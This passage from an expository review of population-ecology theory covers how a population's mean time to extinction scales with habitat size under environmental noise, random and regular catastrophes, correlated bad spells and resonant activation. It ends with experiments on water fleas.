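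The correct scaling law was available throughout the dispute. Donald Ludwig derived the power law for logistic growth in 1976, and formulas published in 1981 by Egbert Leigh and by Charles Tier and Floyd Hanson agreed with it.

Lande's correction does not help every endangered species. He noted that many threatened populations have long-run growth rates near zero or below, and for these a larger habitat adds little time. The practical dispute therefore turns on how r compares with Vₑ/2 in a particular population. Shaffer's proposed standard shows how much depends on it. With r = 0.1 per year, V₁ = 1 and both kinds of noise, a population needs the following carrying capacity for a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years:

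- about 59 if the environment is steady
- about 560 if Vₑ is 0.05
- about 55,000 if Vₑ is 0.1
- more than 10⁶⁰ if Vₑ is 0.2

Halving the environmental variance from 0.1 to 0.05 thus helps the population as much as enlarging its habitat almost a hundredfold. Goodman's scaling argument was wrong, but his practical advice fits this result well. He suggested reducing the variance directly by providing extra food or controlling predators or disease when a population is small or falling fast.

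He also considered dividing a population among several reserves. The whole population fluctuates less than it would in a single reserve if the reserves' bad years are at least partly independent and managers move animals from fuller reserves to depleted ones. For example, two equal reserves might each have a Vₑ of 0.1, with fully independent weather and enough transfers to keep their populations equal. The growth rate of the whole is the average of two independent rates, so its variance is 0.05. This raises the exponent from 1 to 3 without increasing total carrying capacity.

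According to Goodman, several small reserves without transfers between them are worse than one large reserve of the same total size, because nothing restores a population that has died out.

### Antelopes and snares

In *Expand or better manage protected areas*, Dillon, Possingham and Holden (2025) applied Lande's formula to Peter's duiker, a small forest antelope that people in Central Africa hunt with wire snares. They asked whether conservation money would reduce its risk of extinction more if spent on enlarging reserves or on removing snares.

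They took an average growth rate of 0.44 a year without hunting, a variance of 0.0196 and a carrying capacity of 9.7 animals per square kilometre from published field data. These values give an exponent of about 44, and the formula then predicts that an unhunted population with room for only two duikers would last about 870 billion years. This figure is absurd because the formula leaves out demographic noise. In a population of two, one accident could leave the surviving animal without a mate. The growth rate is also too high for Lande's approximation to be reliable, and in 2010 Ovaskainen and Meerson described the case of high growth rates under environmental noise as an open mathematical problem.

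The model is more informative about the conditions under which the duikers decline. Dillon and colleagues assumed that hunters go up to 6.5 km into a reserve, so hunters can reach every part of a circular reserve smaller than about 133 square kilometres. In such a reserve, the duikers' long-run growth rate falls to zero at about 2.7 snares per square kilometre. For a reserve of 100 square kilometres, the formula gives a time to extinction of more than 10³⁰ years with two snares per square kilometre and about 46 years with four. The first figure is meaningless as a forecast, but the large drop correctly marks where hunting turns growth into decline.

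At 22.5 snares per square kilometre, the average density from field studies, the same reserve loses its duikers in about 11 years. Doubling a fully hunted reserve from 50 to 100 square kilometres also doubles its carrying capacity, but adds only about 1.2 years to the time to extinction. Enlarging a reserve helps far more once it has a core that hunters cannot reach, because the protected animals raise the growth rate of the whole population. In the model, reserves above 1,000 square kilometres sustain the species however many snares hunters set near the edge.

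Dillon and colleagues found that expansion was the better investment in all 24 real reserves they examined. Snare patrols would have to become 18 to 433 times more effective to outperform it. The team acknowledges that its model spreads animals evenly through the reserve and fixes how far hunters travel. If hunters responded to a larger reserve or more patrols by moving deeper inside, the safe core would shrink, which would reduce the advantage of expansion.

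## Sudden losses: random, evenly spaced and total

How much a larger carrying capacity, K, protects a population against catastrophes, or shocks, depends on when they come and whether they can kill everyone. If shocks come at random times, the mean time to extinction, T, grows as a power of K, as it does under continuous environmental noise. If they come at regular intervals, T can still grow exponentially with K. If some shocks kill everyone, T has an upper limit, however large K is.

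### Shocks at random times

Lande adapted a 1981 model by Floyd Hanson and Henry Tuckwell, who had published only numerical results for it. Each shock removes a fixed fraction δ of the population. Shocks arrive independently at an average rate λ, so the mean wait for the next one is always 1/λ, however recently the last one struck. As in his other models, the population grows at a rate r up to K and counts as extinct at one individual. The model does not include demographic noise.

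On a logarithmic scale, every shock subtracts the same amount, ε = −ln(1 − δ). Shocks therefore subtract λε per unit of time on average, while growth adds r, and the long-run growth rate is r − λε. The outcome depends on the ratio

γ = λε/r

If γ is above 1, the population declines and T grows only with the logarithm of K. If γ is below 1, T grows like K to the power β/ε, where β is the positive solution of

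β/(e^β − 1) = γ

A single shock cannot kill a large population in this model, because a fixed share always survives. Extinction takes a cluster of several shocks, too close together for the population to regrow between them. Each time K increases by a factor of e^ε, a fatal cluster needs one more shock, which makes fatal clusters rarer by a factor of e^β. T therefore increases by a factor of e^β each time, so it grows like K^(β/ε).

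Lande's example is a shock that cuts the population to 13.5% of its size, so that ε = 2. T then grows faster than K if γ is below 0.313, meaning the shock rate is less than 0.157 times the growth rate. A population that grows at 0.64 a year and suffers such a shock every ten years on average is almost exactly at this threshold, and it needs about three years to recover from one shock.

If this population has a carrying capacity of 100, successive shocks without regrowth reduce it to 13.5, then 1.8, then below one. Three shocks within about 2.2 years will wipe it out. With a carrying capacity of 1,000, it dies out after four shocks within 1.7 years, or after a longer run such as five within 4.8 years. By Lande's exact solution, about one in 30 shocks that strike the population at a carrying capacity of 100 begins a fatal cluster, compared with about one in 300 at a carrying capacity of 1,000.

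The table gives T for the same growth rate and the same size of shock at four different frequencies.

| Average time between shocks (years) | Exponent, β/ε | T at K = 100 (years) | T at K = 1,000 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | 3,300 | 98,000 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 420 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 64 | 220 |
| 2.5 | none (long-run decline) | 14 | 25 |

At K = 1,000, a population lasts about 23 times as long when shocks come every 20 years as when they come every ten. When shocks come every 2.5 years, they subtract 0.8 a year and growth adds only 0.64, so a tenfold increase in K lets the population last 11 years longer.

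These times come from the exact solution, which is cumbersome. Lande also gave a simpler approximation for large populations. It has the right exponent, but in the ten-year case its times are about half the exact ones, because he chose one of its constants somewhat arbitrarily.

### Fewer and larger shocks

The same average loss can come from frequent small shocks or rare large ones. If λε stays fixed, so do γ and β, and the exponent β/ε is inversely proportional to the size of the shocks. With a growth rate of 0.64 a year, all of the following patterns leave a long-run growth rate of 0.44:

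- a cut to 37% every five years on average, which gives an exponent of 2
- a cut to 13.5% every ten years, which gives an exponent of 1
- a cut to 1.8% every 20 years, which gives an exponent of 0.5

Saving up the losses for rarer and larger shocks thus makes a large K much less useful.

Lande left open whether catastrophes are more dangerous than continuous noise, because either can produce the smaller exponent. Schlomann (2017), in *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth*, looked for a fair way to compare them. He started with a population that grows logistically and suffers rare, large shocks, then made the shocks smaller and more frequent until they became indistinguishable from continuous noise. At every step he adjusted the growth rate and the carrying capacity to keep the average population size the same. These adjustments also preserve the long-run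 growth rate and the variance of the fluctuations on a logarithmic scale.

In one series of simulations, the average population size was 6,800 and the initial shocks killed about 96% of the population once every ten units of time. T rose throughout the series, by orders of magnitude in total. Schlomann also varied the carrying capacity, K, and found that T grew as a power of K under both shocks and continuous noise, with a smaller exponent for shocks across a wide range of noise strengths. For the parameters of that series, Lande's formulas also give a smaller exponent for shocks, about 0.63 for the initial shocks compared with 1.36 for continuous noise. A tenfold increase in K therefore multiplies T by about four under the initial shocks and by about 23 under continuous noise.

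When two populations have the same long-run growth and variance, the one that suffers rare, large shocks is at greater risk of extinction than the one under continuous noise. A few badly timed shocks can wipe out a large population, whereas continuous noise does so only through a long run of bad luck.

Census records may not reveal the difference. Schlomann showed that the average population size in his model is

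K(1 − λε/r)

which depends on the frequency and size of shocks only through their product. He advised against estimating the two separately from population data, because such estimates are very poorly constrained. Yet the exponent depends on the size of the shocks as well as on the product. Shocks that halve the population every 3.5 years lead to the same average size as cuts to 13.5% every ten years, but raise the exponent from 1 to 2.9.

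### Shocks at regular intervals

If the cuts to 13.5% come exactly every ten years, a population of 100 falls to about 14, regrows to 100 within about three years and stays there until the next cut. In Lande's model it would never die out, because the shocks cannot cluster and the model leaves out demographic noise, meaning chance variation in individual births and deaths. In a real population, this noise can wipe out the few survivors before they multiply.

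The risk is easy to calculate if the population always regrows fully between cuts. Suppose each individual independently has a 10% chance of surviving a cut, and each survivor has a 50% chance of founding a lasting lineage, as when individuals produce an average of two offspring per lifetime. Each member of the full population then has a 5% chance of founding a lasting lineage. The population dies out if all K members fail to do so, which has a probability of 0.95^K per cut.

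| Carrying capacity, K | Chance of extinction per cut | Average number of cuts until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 170 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 28,500 |
| 400 | about 1 in 800 million | 800 million |

T grows exponentially with K, but with a small coefficient, like e^(0.051K) compared with e^(0.386K) for the same kind of population in a steady environment. Doubling T requires raising the carrying capacity by 13 or 14 individuals instead of two, and a population needs about 7.5 times the carrying capacity to have the same exponent as in a steady environment.

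The cut itself rarely kills everyone in a large population. At K = 100, the chance that no one survives is about 0.003%, so nearly all of the 0.6% extinction risk comes from survivors whose lineages die out afterwards. At K = 20, a third of the extinctions happen in the cut itself. If exactly 10% of the population always survived, the risk per cut would be lower, at 25% for K = 20 and 0.1% for K = 100, but it would still fall exponentially as K grows.

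Timing alone can therefore greatly change how long a population lasts. If a population of 100 is cut to 13.5% of its size exactly every ten years, and half of the survivors found lasting lineages, it lasts about 11,000 years on average. With the same cuts at random times, Lande's model gives about 420 years. For a population of 1,000, the figures are around 10³¹ years with evenly spaced cuts and 4,300 years with random ones. The figures for random cuts leave out individual accidents, which would shorten the times further.

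Regular spacing helps only if the population has time to regrow between cuts. If the next cut comes sooner, it hits fewer individuals and the risk of extinction rises. If growth between cuts cannot make up for the losses, the population declines whether the cuts are regular or random.

But the spacing does not have to be perfect. Suppose two cuts sometimes fall together, but never three. About 1% of the population survives a double cut and half of these survivors start lasting lineages, so the chance of extinction is about 0.995^K. The coefficient of K in the exponent is ten times smaller than for a single cut, but the time to extinction still grows exponentially with K. The power law appears when any number of shocks can fall close together, because a larger population then lasts only until a larger cluster occurs.

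Physicists have worked out the effect of a single interruption in more detail. Assaf, Kamenev and Meerson (2008), in *On population extinction risk in the aftermath of a catastrophic event*, modelled a population in which births stop completely for a while and then return to normal. After a long interruption, the added probability of extinction is roughly

exp[−(B − 1)n]

where B is the normal number of births per lifetime, assumed to be only slightly above one, and n is the number of individuals expected to survive the interruption. The argument about founding lineages leads to the same result, because each survivor's chance of success, 1 − 1/B, is close to B − 1 when B is close to one.

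In one of their numerical tests, B was 1.08 and the carrying capacity was 800. Undisturbed, this population would last about 6 × 10¹³ lifetimes on average. Stopping births for 2.5 lifetimes leaves about 60 survivors and reduces the exponent from about 35 to about 5. The theory does not give the factor in front of the exponential, but the chance of extinction can be estimated as the chance that every survivor's lineage dies out, which is around 1%. One such interruption is therefore more likely to cause extinction than billions of lifetimes of ordinary chance deaths. Stopping births for only a tenth of a lifetime still reduces the exponent by about 5%.

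### Seasons

Many environments vary in a regular cycle without sudden cuts. *Population extinction in a time-modulated environment* (Assaf, Kamenev and Meerson, 2008) models a birth rate that rises and falls in a smooth wave. Individuals in the model reproduce one at a time, and pairs that meet can destroy each other, which limits the population. When the birth rate is constant, T grows roughly like e^(0.614K).

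If the birth rate changes slowly, the population size follows it up and down, and almost all extinctions happen near the low point of the cycle. A birth rate that swings by 20% around its average therefore reduces the exponent by 20%, to 0.491K. At K = 100, this shortens T by a factor of about 17,000, although T still grows exponentially with K.

Faster cycles do less damage because the population has less time to shrink before conditions improve. With a swing of 60%, a very slow cycle would reduce the coefficient from 0.614 to 0.245. Numerical solutions give 0.467 when the cycle lasts about six times as long as the population takes to respond to a change, and 0.576 when it lasts about three times as long. One long lean season would therefore harm a farm pest or a seasonal infection more than several short ones with the same low birth rate.

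A smooth wave disturbs a population more gently than a sudden cut, but in both cases the low point is never lower than in earlier cycles. A large population therefore always has many members at the low point, and its extinction still requires many separate chance deaths.

*Population Extinction under Bursty Reproduction in a Time Modulated Environment* (Vilk and Assaf, 2018) extended both results to populations in which the number of offspring per birth varies. A changing environment shortened T in every case studied. Large litters also shortened T, as they do in a steady environment, but made less difference when the birth rate varied over time. At the low point of the cycle the population is already small, and T is less sensitive to anything that multiplies the exponent.

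### Shocks that can kill everyone

If some shocks leave no survivors, neither scaling law holds. Suppose each shock kills the entire population with probability p. If shocks arrive at a rate of λ, fatal ones arrive at a rate of λp, and the mean wait for one is 1/(λp). T cannot be longer than this, however large K is.

For example, if shocks come every ten years on average and one in 50 is total, T cannot exceed 500 years. When the remaining shocks are Lande's cuts to 13.5%, adding the two extinction rates gives the following times:

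- about 230 years for K = 100
- about 450 years for K = 1,000
- about 494 years for K = 10,000

The largest of these populations would last about 44,000 years without total shocks. When total shocks do occur, a population of 1,000 is already within 10% of the limit. Making those shocks half as common would prolong its survival far more than making the population ten times as large.

When a shock neither spares a fixed fraction of the population nor kills everyone, the time to extinction depends heavily on how survival varies from one shock to the next. *Catastrophe-Dispersion Models in Random and Varying Environments Across Generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026) describes several standard assumptions about how many individuals survive. In a binomial catastrophe, each individual survives independently with the same probability. In a uniform catastrophe, every number of survivors from zero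 to one less than the previous population size is equally likely.

The chance of a nearly complete loss matters more than the average loss, which is a poor guide to the danger. A uniform catastrophe kills only about half the population on average, yet it has a 1% chance of wiping out a population of 100. A binomial catastrophe with 10% survival kills 90% on average, but its chance of wiping out the same population is only about 0.003%. For a population of 1,000, the chances are 0.1% under the uniform catastrophe and less than one in 10⁴⁵ under the binomial one. Under uniform catastrophes, a population of at most K individuals has at least a 1/K chance of dying out at each shock. T therefore cannot exceed K/λ, so it grows at most linearly with K, however quickly the population recovers.

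### Refuges and dispersal

A refuge that shocks cannot reach can raise the limit. *Switching between phenotypes and population extinction* (2011) finds that persisters, such as dormant bacteria that survive an antibiotic, greatly reduce a population's extra risk of extinction from a temporary period of adverse conditions.

A refuge helps more if it grows with the population. Suppose ten individuals are always out of reach and each has a one-half chance of founding a lasting lineage. About 1 in 1,000 shocks that kill everyone else would then end the population. In the earlier example, this raises the limit on T from 500 years to about 500,000, but a limit remains as long as the refuge never holds more than ten individuals. If the refuge always holds 10% of the population, T has no fixed limit, because the chance that every lineage from the refuge fails decreases exponentially with K.

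Dispersal offers another form of protection when survivors can start again in different places. In de Lima and Machado's model, a colony grows from one founder until a catastrophe strikes it, and the survivors then leave to found new colonies. Each colony has its own catastrophe at its own time, so one event does not destroy them all. The number of new colonies depends on how the survivors spread out. With five survivors and three free sites, the four rules in the model give these averages:

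| Dispersal rule | Average number of new colonies |
|---|---|
| Every survivor founds a colony, with no limit on sites | 5 |
| Survivors fill as many of the three sites as they can | 3 |
| Each survivor picks one of the three sites at random | 2.6 |
| Every possible division of survivors among the sites is equally likely | 2.1 |

When survivors choose sites at random, some land at the same site, where only one colony can grow. The last rule gives more weight to divisions that put many survivors in one site, so even fewer survivors start colonies. De Lima and Machado proved that the four averages keep the same order for any number of sites and any pattern of survival, although some can be equal.

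The model also lets conditions change for all colonies at once, from one generation of colonies to the next. The long-term outcome depends on the average logarithm of the number of new colonies per old one, much as a single population's outcome depends on its long-run growth rate. Suppose good and bad generations are equally likely, and each colony founds three new ones on average in a good generation and 0.4 in a bad one. A good and a bad generation together multiply the number of colonies by 1.2, so the colonies have a chance of persisting indefinitely, since the model does not cap their number. If wasteful dispersal lowers the figure for bad generations to 0.3, the product is 0.9 and extinction is certain, even though each colony still founds 1.65 new ones on average across good and bad generations.

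## Long bad spells and environments that never turn deadly

Lande's power law assumes that the growth rate at one moment is independent of its value at the next, and that it can fall without limit. If bad spells last long enough, a larger carrying capacity, K, barely lengthens the mean time to extinction, T. If conditions never get bad enough to shrink the population, T grows exponentially with K again.

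### Bad spells that outlast the population

Suppose a population shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year whenever conditions are bad. It takes 69 years to fall from 1,000 individuals to one, and 76 years to fall from 2,000. Suppose also that a bad spell is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. If bad spells last five years on average, about one in a million is long enough to wipe out the population of 1,000, and about one in four million is long enough to wipe out the population of 2,000. If they last 100 years on average, half wipe out the smaller population and 47% wipe out the larger one.

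In *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008), Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii worked out how T depends on the length of bad spells. Their model population grows logistically, and its growth rate is normally distributed around an average r, with variance v and correlation time t_c. They assumed that births only slightly exceed deaths even when the population is small. In a steady environment, T then grows like e^(rK/V₁), as Leigh had found, where V₁ is the variance from individual luck.

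When fluctuations are brief compared with 1/r, the time the population needs to recover from a loss, they act like Lande's environmental noise with a variance of

Vₑ = 2vt_c

Swings of the same size therefore do twice as much damage if they last twice as long, because they have less chance to cancel out. If this noise is also weak, T grows roughly like

exp[(rK/V₁) × (1 − VₑK/(3V₁))]

This is still close to exponential scaling, but with a smaller coefficient. The coefficient falls by an amount proportional to K, so noise that hardly affects a small population can strongly affect a large one. (Ovaskainen and Meerson print this reduction as proportional to K², but in the original the K² applies to the reduction in the whole exponent.) Once VₑK is much larger than V₁, extinction time follows Lande's power law, with an exponent of 2r/Vₑ, where r is the long-run growth rate.

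Long-lasting fluctuations give a different result. T is then of the order of

exp[r²/(2v + rV₁/K)]

For a large K, the term with K becomes negligible and leaves exp(r²/2v), which does not depend on K at all.

The formula comes from a trade-off, because worse spells are rarer but make extinction by chance deaths more likely. In the most likely route to extinction, the growth rate slowly sinks to a low but still positive value, and chance deaths then wipe out the population. With r = 0.1, V₁ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.025 in the growth rate, the growth rate sinks to 0.044 for K = 100 and to 0.007 for K = 1,000. Extinction thus requires a somewhat worse spell in a larger population, but it does not require one much worse than zero growth at any population size, so the required severity soon stops increasing with K.

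The table gives the exponential factor in T for r = 0.1 and V₁ = 1. The brief fluctuations have a correlation time of one unit.

| K | Steady environment | Brief fluctuations, r two standard deviations above zero | Long-lasting, r two standard deviations above zero | Long-lasting, r four standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 | 5,700 | 5.3 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 10²⁰ | 7.1 | 1,600 |
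| 10,000 | 10⁴³⁴ | 2 × 10⁵² | 7.4 | 2,800 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 7.4 | 3,000 |

The fluctuations in the two middle columns are the same size and differ only in duration. When they are long-lasting, increasing K from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the exponential factor by about 4%. Halving the size of the fluctuations, which puts zero growth four standard deviations away instead of two, eventually multiplies that factor by about 400.

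These figures leave out a factor in front of the exponential, which matters when the exponential is as small as 7. Assaf and Meerson describe a similar case in gene regulation, where a cell switches from one stable state to another only once strong, slow noise reaches a level that makes the switch almost immediate. By the same reasoning, T for a large population is roughly the time until the growth rate first falls to zero. For the bell-shaped noise used here, that takes about ten correlation times if the mean growth rate is two standard deviations above zero and about 2,000 if it is four. With a correlation time of a century, the population would last roughly 1,000 years in the first case and 200,000 in the second.

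K drops out only if bad spells last long enough for the given population. Kamenev and colleagues require t_c to be much longer than both 1/r and vK/(r²V₁). In the example with two standard deviations, this means much longer than 25 time units for K = 100 and much longer than 250 for K = 1,000. If K keeps increasing while t_c stays the same, most bad spells eventually end before the population dies out, and the power law returns. With a correlation time of 200 units, for example, the power law applies fully only when K is far above 20 billion.

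Spanio, Hidalgo and Muñoz (2017) studied this limit of very large populations in *Impact of environmental colored noise in single-species population dynamics*. They used the stochastic logistic model with a birth rate that varies in the same way, and found that T always grows as a power of the number of places, with an exponent of r/(vt_c). Simulations of individual births and deaths agreed with the formula when there were enough places. With a variance of 0.05 and a growth rate of 0.1, the exponent is 2 when the correlation time is 1, and 0.5 when it is 4. When the exponent is below 1, the population repeatedly nearly goes extinct and recovers.

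### Environments with a worst case

A bell curve has no lowest value, so every environment in these models sometimes becomes deadly. Yahalom and colleagues studied an environment with only two states. The growth rate of a small population is r + σ in the good state and r − σ in the bad one, and each spell lasts τ on average. T then follows one of three laws:

- If the average growth rate, r, is negative, T grows only logarithmically, as in any declining population.
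- If r is positive but the population shrinks in the bad state, T grows as a power of K.
- If the population grows even in the bad state, T grows exponentially with K.

In the power-law case, Yahalom and colleagues found an exponent of 2r/(σ²τ) when the swings are large compared with r, and 1/[τ(σ − r)] when the bad state is only just deadly. If a spell is equally likely to end at any moment, both are limits of a single formula:

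c = 2r/[τ(σ² − r²)]

The exponent is inversely proportional to the length of the spells. The following values are for a population that grows at 0.3 in good spells and shrinks at 0.1 in bad ones, so r = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

| Average length of a spell | Exponent, c | Effect on T of doubling K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | × 100 |
| 5 | 1.3 | × 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.33 | × 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.07 | × 1.05 |

The exponent also rises without limit as the bad state becomes milder. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.11, the population shrinks at a rate of only 0.01 in bad spells, and c is about 95. The diffusion approximation gives about 17 because it depends on the swings only through σ²τ. Small, long swings can have the same σ²τ as large, short ones, even when only the large ones bring the growth rate below zero.

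When growth stays positive in the bad state, only individual accidents can cause extinction. They do so mainly during bad spells, so for a large population the coefficient of K in the exponent is the same as if the bad state were permanent. In the stochastic logistic model with 1,000 places, where individuals have three offspring per lifetime in good spells and 1.5 in bad ones, the exponential factor in T is about 10³¹. In a steady environment with the average of 2.25 offspring, it would be about 10¹¹¹. A fatal decline takes about 14 lifetimes in the bad state. Even if bad spells last only one lifetime on average, about one in a million lasts that long, and a factor of a million is tiny compared with the factor of 10⁸⁰ between the two results.

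If growth in the bad state is exactly zero, T grows faster than any power of K but more slowly than an exponential. A population without growth takes a time proportional to √K to die out, so Yahalom and colleagues expected the logarithm of T to grow like √K. Their numerical solutions gave an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.5. They suspect that the wide spread of extinction times in the bad state explains the difference.

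If environmental noise is unbounded, T cannot grow exponentially with K, however rare the deadly states are. Suppose a population is safe in ordinary good and bad years, but once in a million years a much worse spell begins, in which it shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a year. If such spells last ten years on average, a fraction K^(−0.2) of them last long enough to kill everyone. T is then at most about four million years for K = 1,000 and 16 million for K = 1,000,000, whereas ordinary accidents might take 10³¹ years to wipe out the same population. The danger from the spells falls only as a power of K, while the danger from accidents falls exponentially, so the spells are always the greater danger once K is large enough.

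According to Yahalom and colleagues, the difference between an exponential law and a power law with a very large exponent almost never matters in practice. With an exponent of 95, doubling K multiplies T by about 10²⁸, and no population needs more protection than that. They consider it more useful to know how a population declines. If r is small compared with σ, the population's size varies widely and its final decline can last for much of its existence. Managers can then detect the decline with a census in time to look for a cause, such as grazing or fishing. If r is close to σ, the population stays near its usual size until a rare run of bad years wipes it out, and a short census gives almost no warning.

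### The most dangerous length of spell

The results so far compare the exponential part of T. In actual years, the longest spells are not always the most dangerous, because if a population starts in good conditions, the first bad spell may not come for a very long time.

Spalding, Doering and Flierl (2017), in *Resonant Activation of Population Extinctions*, modelled a population whose death rate switches at random between a good and a bad state. The carrying capacity is 40 in the good state and 30 in the bad one, and both last equally long on average. A population that always had good conditions would last about 30 million generations, and one that always had bad conditions about 80,000. They then varied the speed of switching, starting each population with 40 individuals in the good state:

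- If spells last much longer than 30 million generations, the population usually dies out before conditions change, and T is about 30 million generations.
- If spells are shorter than that but still much longer than 80,000 generations, the first bad spell is nearly always fatal. T is then about as long as the wait for it, so shorter spells mean earlier extinction.
- If spells last between about ten and 10,000 generations, good conditions usually return in time to save the population. It still spends half its time in the bad state, and T stays near its minimum of about 160,000 generations.
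- If spells are much shorter than a generation, the population experiences only the average death rate, and T rises to about a million generations.

Physicists call this resonant activation. Charles Doering and Jonathan Gadoua described it in 1992 for a particle trapped behind a barrier whose height fluctuates. The particle escapes fastest when the barrier fluctuates at an intermediate rate.

Spalding and colleagues also made the bad spells rarer and more severe while keeping the average death rate the same. The minimum became much deeper, as their approximate formula shows:

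| Death rate in bad spells, compared with good ones | Length of good spells, compared with bad ones | Most dangerous length of bad spell (generations) | T at that length (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | equal | 10 to 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.6 times | 5 times | about 250 | 2,500 |
| 11.1 times | 100 times | about 1 | 200 |

With very rapid switching, all three populations would last about a million generations. Each is in the most danger when bad spells are just long enough to have a good chance of killing it. The share of time spent in the bad state is fixed, so longer spells come too rarely to do more harm, while shorter ones usually end before the population dies out.

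T has no minimum if the average conditions are deadly. Good spells are then too short to help the population when switching is rapid, and T only falls as switching gets faster. T also has no minimum if the population starts in the bad state. The population then survives longest under rapid switching, because good conditions arrive sooner.

Normally distributed noise can produce the same effect. In the gene-regulation model that Assaf and Meerson describe, switches between two stable states happen fastest when the noise has an intermediate correlation time, which is inversely proportional to the noise's variance. Lengthening brief fluctuations makes a switch easier, but beyond a certain length, extending them only delays the next large one.

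Spalding and colleagues speculate that evolution would make the short-spell side of the minimum safer, because a population that has survived many short bad spells has had a chance to adapt to them. One long spell can wipe out a population that has never met such conditions.

### Why studies of longer spells disagreed

Biologists call environmental noise red if bad years tend to follow bad years, and blue if bad years tend to follow good ones. For decades, studies disagreed on whether red noise is more dangerous than white noise, in which each year is independent of the last. *Coloured noise time series as appropriate models for environmental variation* (2020), a review, describes simulations in which populations grew under red noise and declined to extinction under blue noise. By contrast, Kamenev and colleagues found that red noise shortens the time to extinction.

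The effect of longer spells depends on what is held fixed as they lengthen. Kamenev and colleagues fixed v, the variance of the growth rate at any one moment. If one instead fixes Vₑ = 2vt_c, which measures the cumulative size of the fluctuations over a long period, longer spells have to be milder. For the population in the first table with K = 1,000 and brief fluctuations, the exponent of T is 46. Lengthening the correlation time from one unit to 1,000 reduces it to about 2 if v is fixed, but raises it to about 95 if Vₑ is fixed. Red noise can therefore be disastrous or nearly harmless under the same theory, depending on which quantity is fixed. Ovaskainen and Meerson list the time scale on which researchers measure the noise as one source of the conflicting results. A short census can also mislead, since 30 years of records may fall entirely within one good spell and miss most of the variation.

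Whether long spells look safer also depends on the length of the study. If good and bad spells last 1,000 years on average and a population starts in a good one, it has only a 5% chance of meeting a bad one within 50 years. If spells average ten years, it will almost certainly meet one. A simulation that stops after 50 years can therefore make long spells look safer even if they are more dangerous over several thousand years.

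Studies also differed in how they limited the population. Without a ceiling, red noise can reduce the risk of extinction, because a long run of good years can make a population so large that later bad years hardly threaten it. Under a firm ceiling, good years add nothing once the population has recovered, so it can't build up a surplus to offset a long run of bad years. According to the same review, Morales found in 1999 that red noise increases the risk of extinction if it affects population growth but decreases it if it affects the carrying capacity.

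*Impact of Colored Environmental Noise on the Extinction of a Long-Lived Stochastic Population* (2012) models populations with a strong Allee effect, which tend to die out once they fall below a critical size. Under weak noise T still grows exponentially with K, but under strong noise it hardly depends on K, even if the fluctuations are brief. This is because the critical size in the model is a fixed fraction of K, so bad conditions have to shrink a large population by the same percentage as a small one to push it below that size. Here too, longer spells hasten extinction if the variance of the noise at any one moment stays fixed, but the paper notes that a simple model will not settle the debate about red noise.

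## Populations observed until they died out

To test whether the mean time to extinction, T, grows exponentially with the carrying capacity, K, or as a power of K, researchers have to keep populations of several sizes in the same conditions until every one has died out. Only one experiment appears to have compared the two laws directly, and it had too few populations to give a firm answer. Other experiments have tested whether variable conditions hasten extinction or whether small populations die out sooner.

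### Water fleas in connected chambers

The water flea *Daphnia magna* is a small freshwater crustacean that can reproduce without mating. *Scaling of extinction time with habitat size across six orders of magnitude* (2025) describes 35 populations, each in a row of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 small chambers. The title's "orders of magnitude" are doublings, so the range is 32-fold. Channels three millimetres wide let one adult at a time swim between neighbouring chambers. The researchers put two animals in each chamber, kept the light constant and counted the animals every day. They declared a population extinct after three days with no animals, and continued until all 35 had died out.

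They then fitted two curves to the extinction times, with k as the number of chambers and a and b as constants:

- T = a × bᵏ for the exponential law
- T = a × kᵇ for the power law

Both curves have two constants, so they can be compared by how closely each fits the data. The team calls the experiment the first empirical test of these predictions. In their summary, they do not say which curve fits better, and they warn that the sample size limits the statistical power. Ten populations had a single chamber, but each of the three largest sizes had only four populations. If extinction times follow an exponential distribution, the average of four has a standard error of half its value.

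The number of counts gives a rough limit on how fast T can have grown with the number of chambers. The team compared 4,164 pairs of daily counts, or about 119 days per population. Even if all those days came from the four largest populations, they would have lasted only about 1,040 days each on average. If single-chamber populations lasted at least a week on average, then under the exponential law each added chamber lengthened T by less than 18%. By comparison, in the steady-environment model with two offspring per lifetime, adding five individuals to K multiplies T by nearly seven. If the exponential law holds in these chambers, its coefficient is therefore far smaller than in a well-mixed population with plenty of food.

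The layout may explain part of this. If no animal ever left its chamber and the chambers' populations died out independently, the last of the 32 populations would survive only about four times as long as a single one. T can grow faster than that only if animals recolonize empty chambers, and in a long row they must pass through one narrow channel after another to do so.

### Why large populations outlast the experiment

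The exponential law is hard to test because it predicts that large populations will last so long. The table uses the steady-environment model with two offspring per lifetime and assumes a lifetime of one week, roughly a generation of water fleas.

| Carrying capacity, K | T (lifetimes) | T if a lifetime lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 3 months |
| 13 | 183 | 3.5 years |
| 20 | 2,040 | 39 years |
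| 50 | 120 million | 2.3 million years |

In this model, a researcher with three or four years could measure T only for carrying capacities up to about 13. The two laws look similar over this narrow range. An exponential curve through the values for K = 5 and K = 13 predicts 49 weeks at K = 9, and a power law through the same two points predicts 66. Because extinction times vary widely, the researcher would need dozens of populations of each size to tell these predictions apart.

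Studying organisms that breed faster only slightly extends the range of population sizes that can be observed until extinction. If a lifetime lasted half an hour, as it might for bacteria, the population with K = 20 would die out in about six weeks, but the one with K = 50 would still take nearly 7,000 years.

Researchers can make a population die out sooner by giving the animals less food, but this lowers the growth rate as well as K. If the long-run growth rate falls to zero or below, neither law applies. At higher food levels, water fleas persisted for more than a year, according to *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations*. Experiments that finish on time therefore tend to use populations that were already close to failing.

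### Habitat size, food and founders

Drake and Griffen (2008), in *Extinction in experimental populations*, tried to separate the effects of growth rate and carrying capacity on persistence. They kept water fleas in habitats of two sizes with three levels of food and estimated both quantities from the population counts. When they compared doubling the food with doubling the habitat size, the growth rate had about three times as much effect on persistence as the carrying capacity. Yet food and habitat size were about equally important overall, because the larger habitats unexpectedly changed the animals' ability to reproduce.

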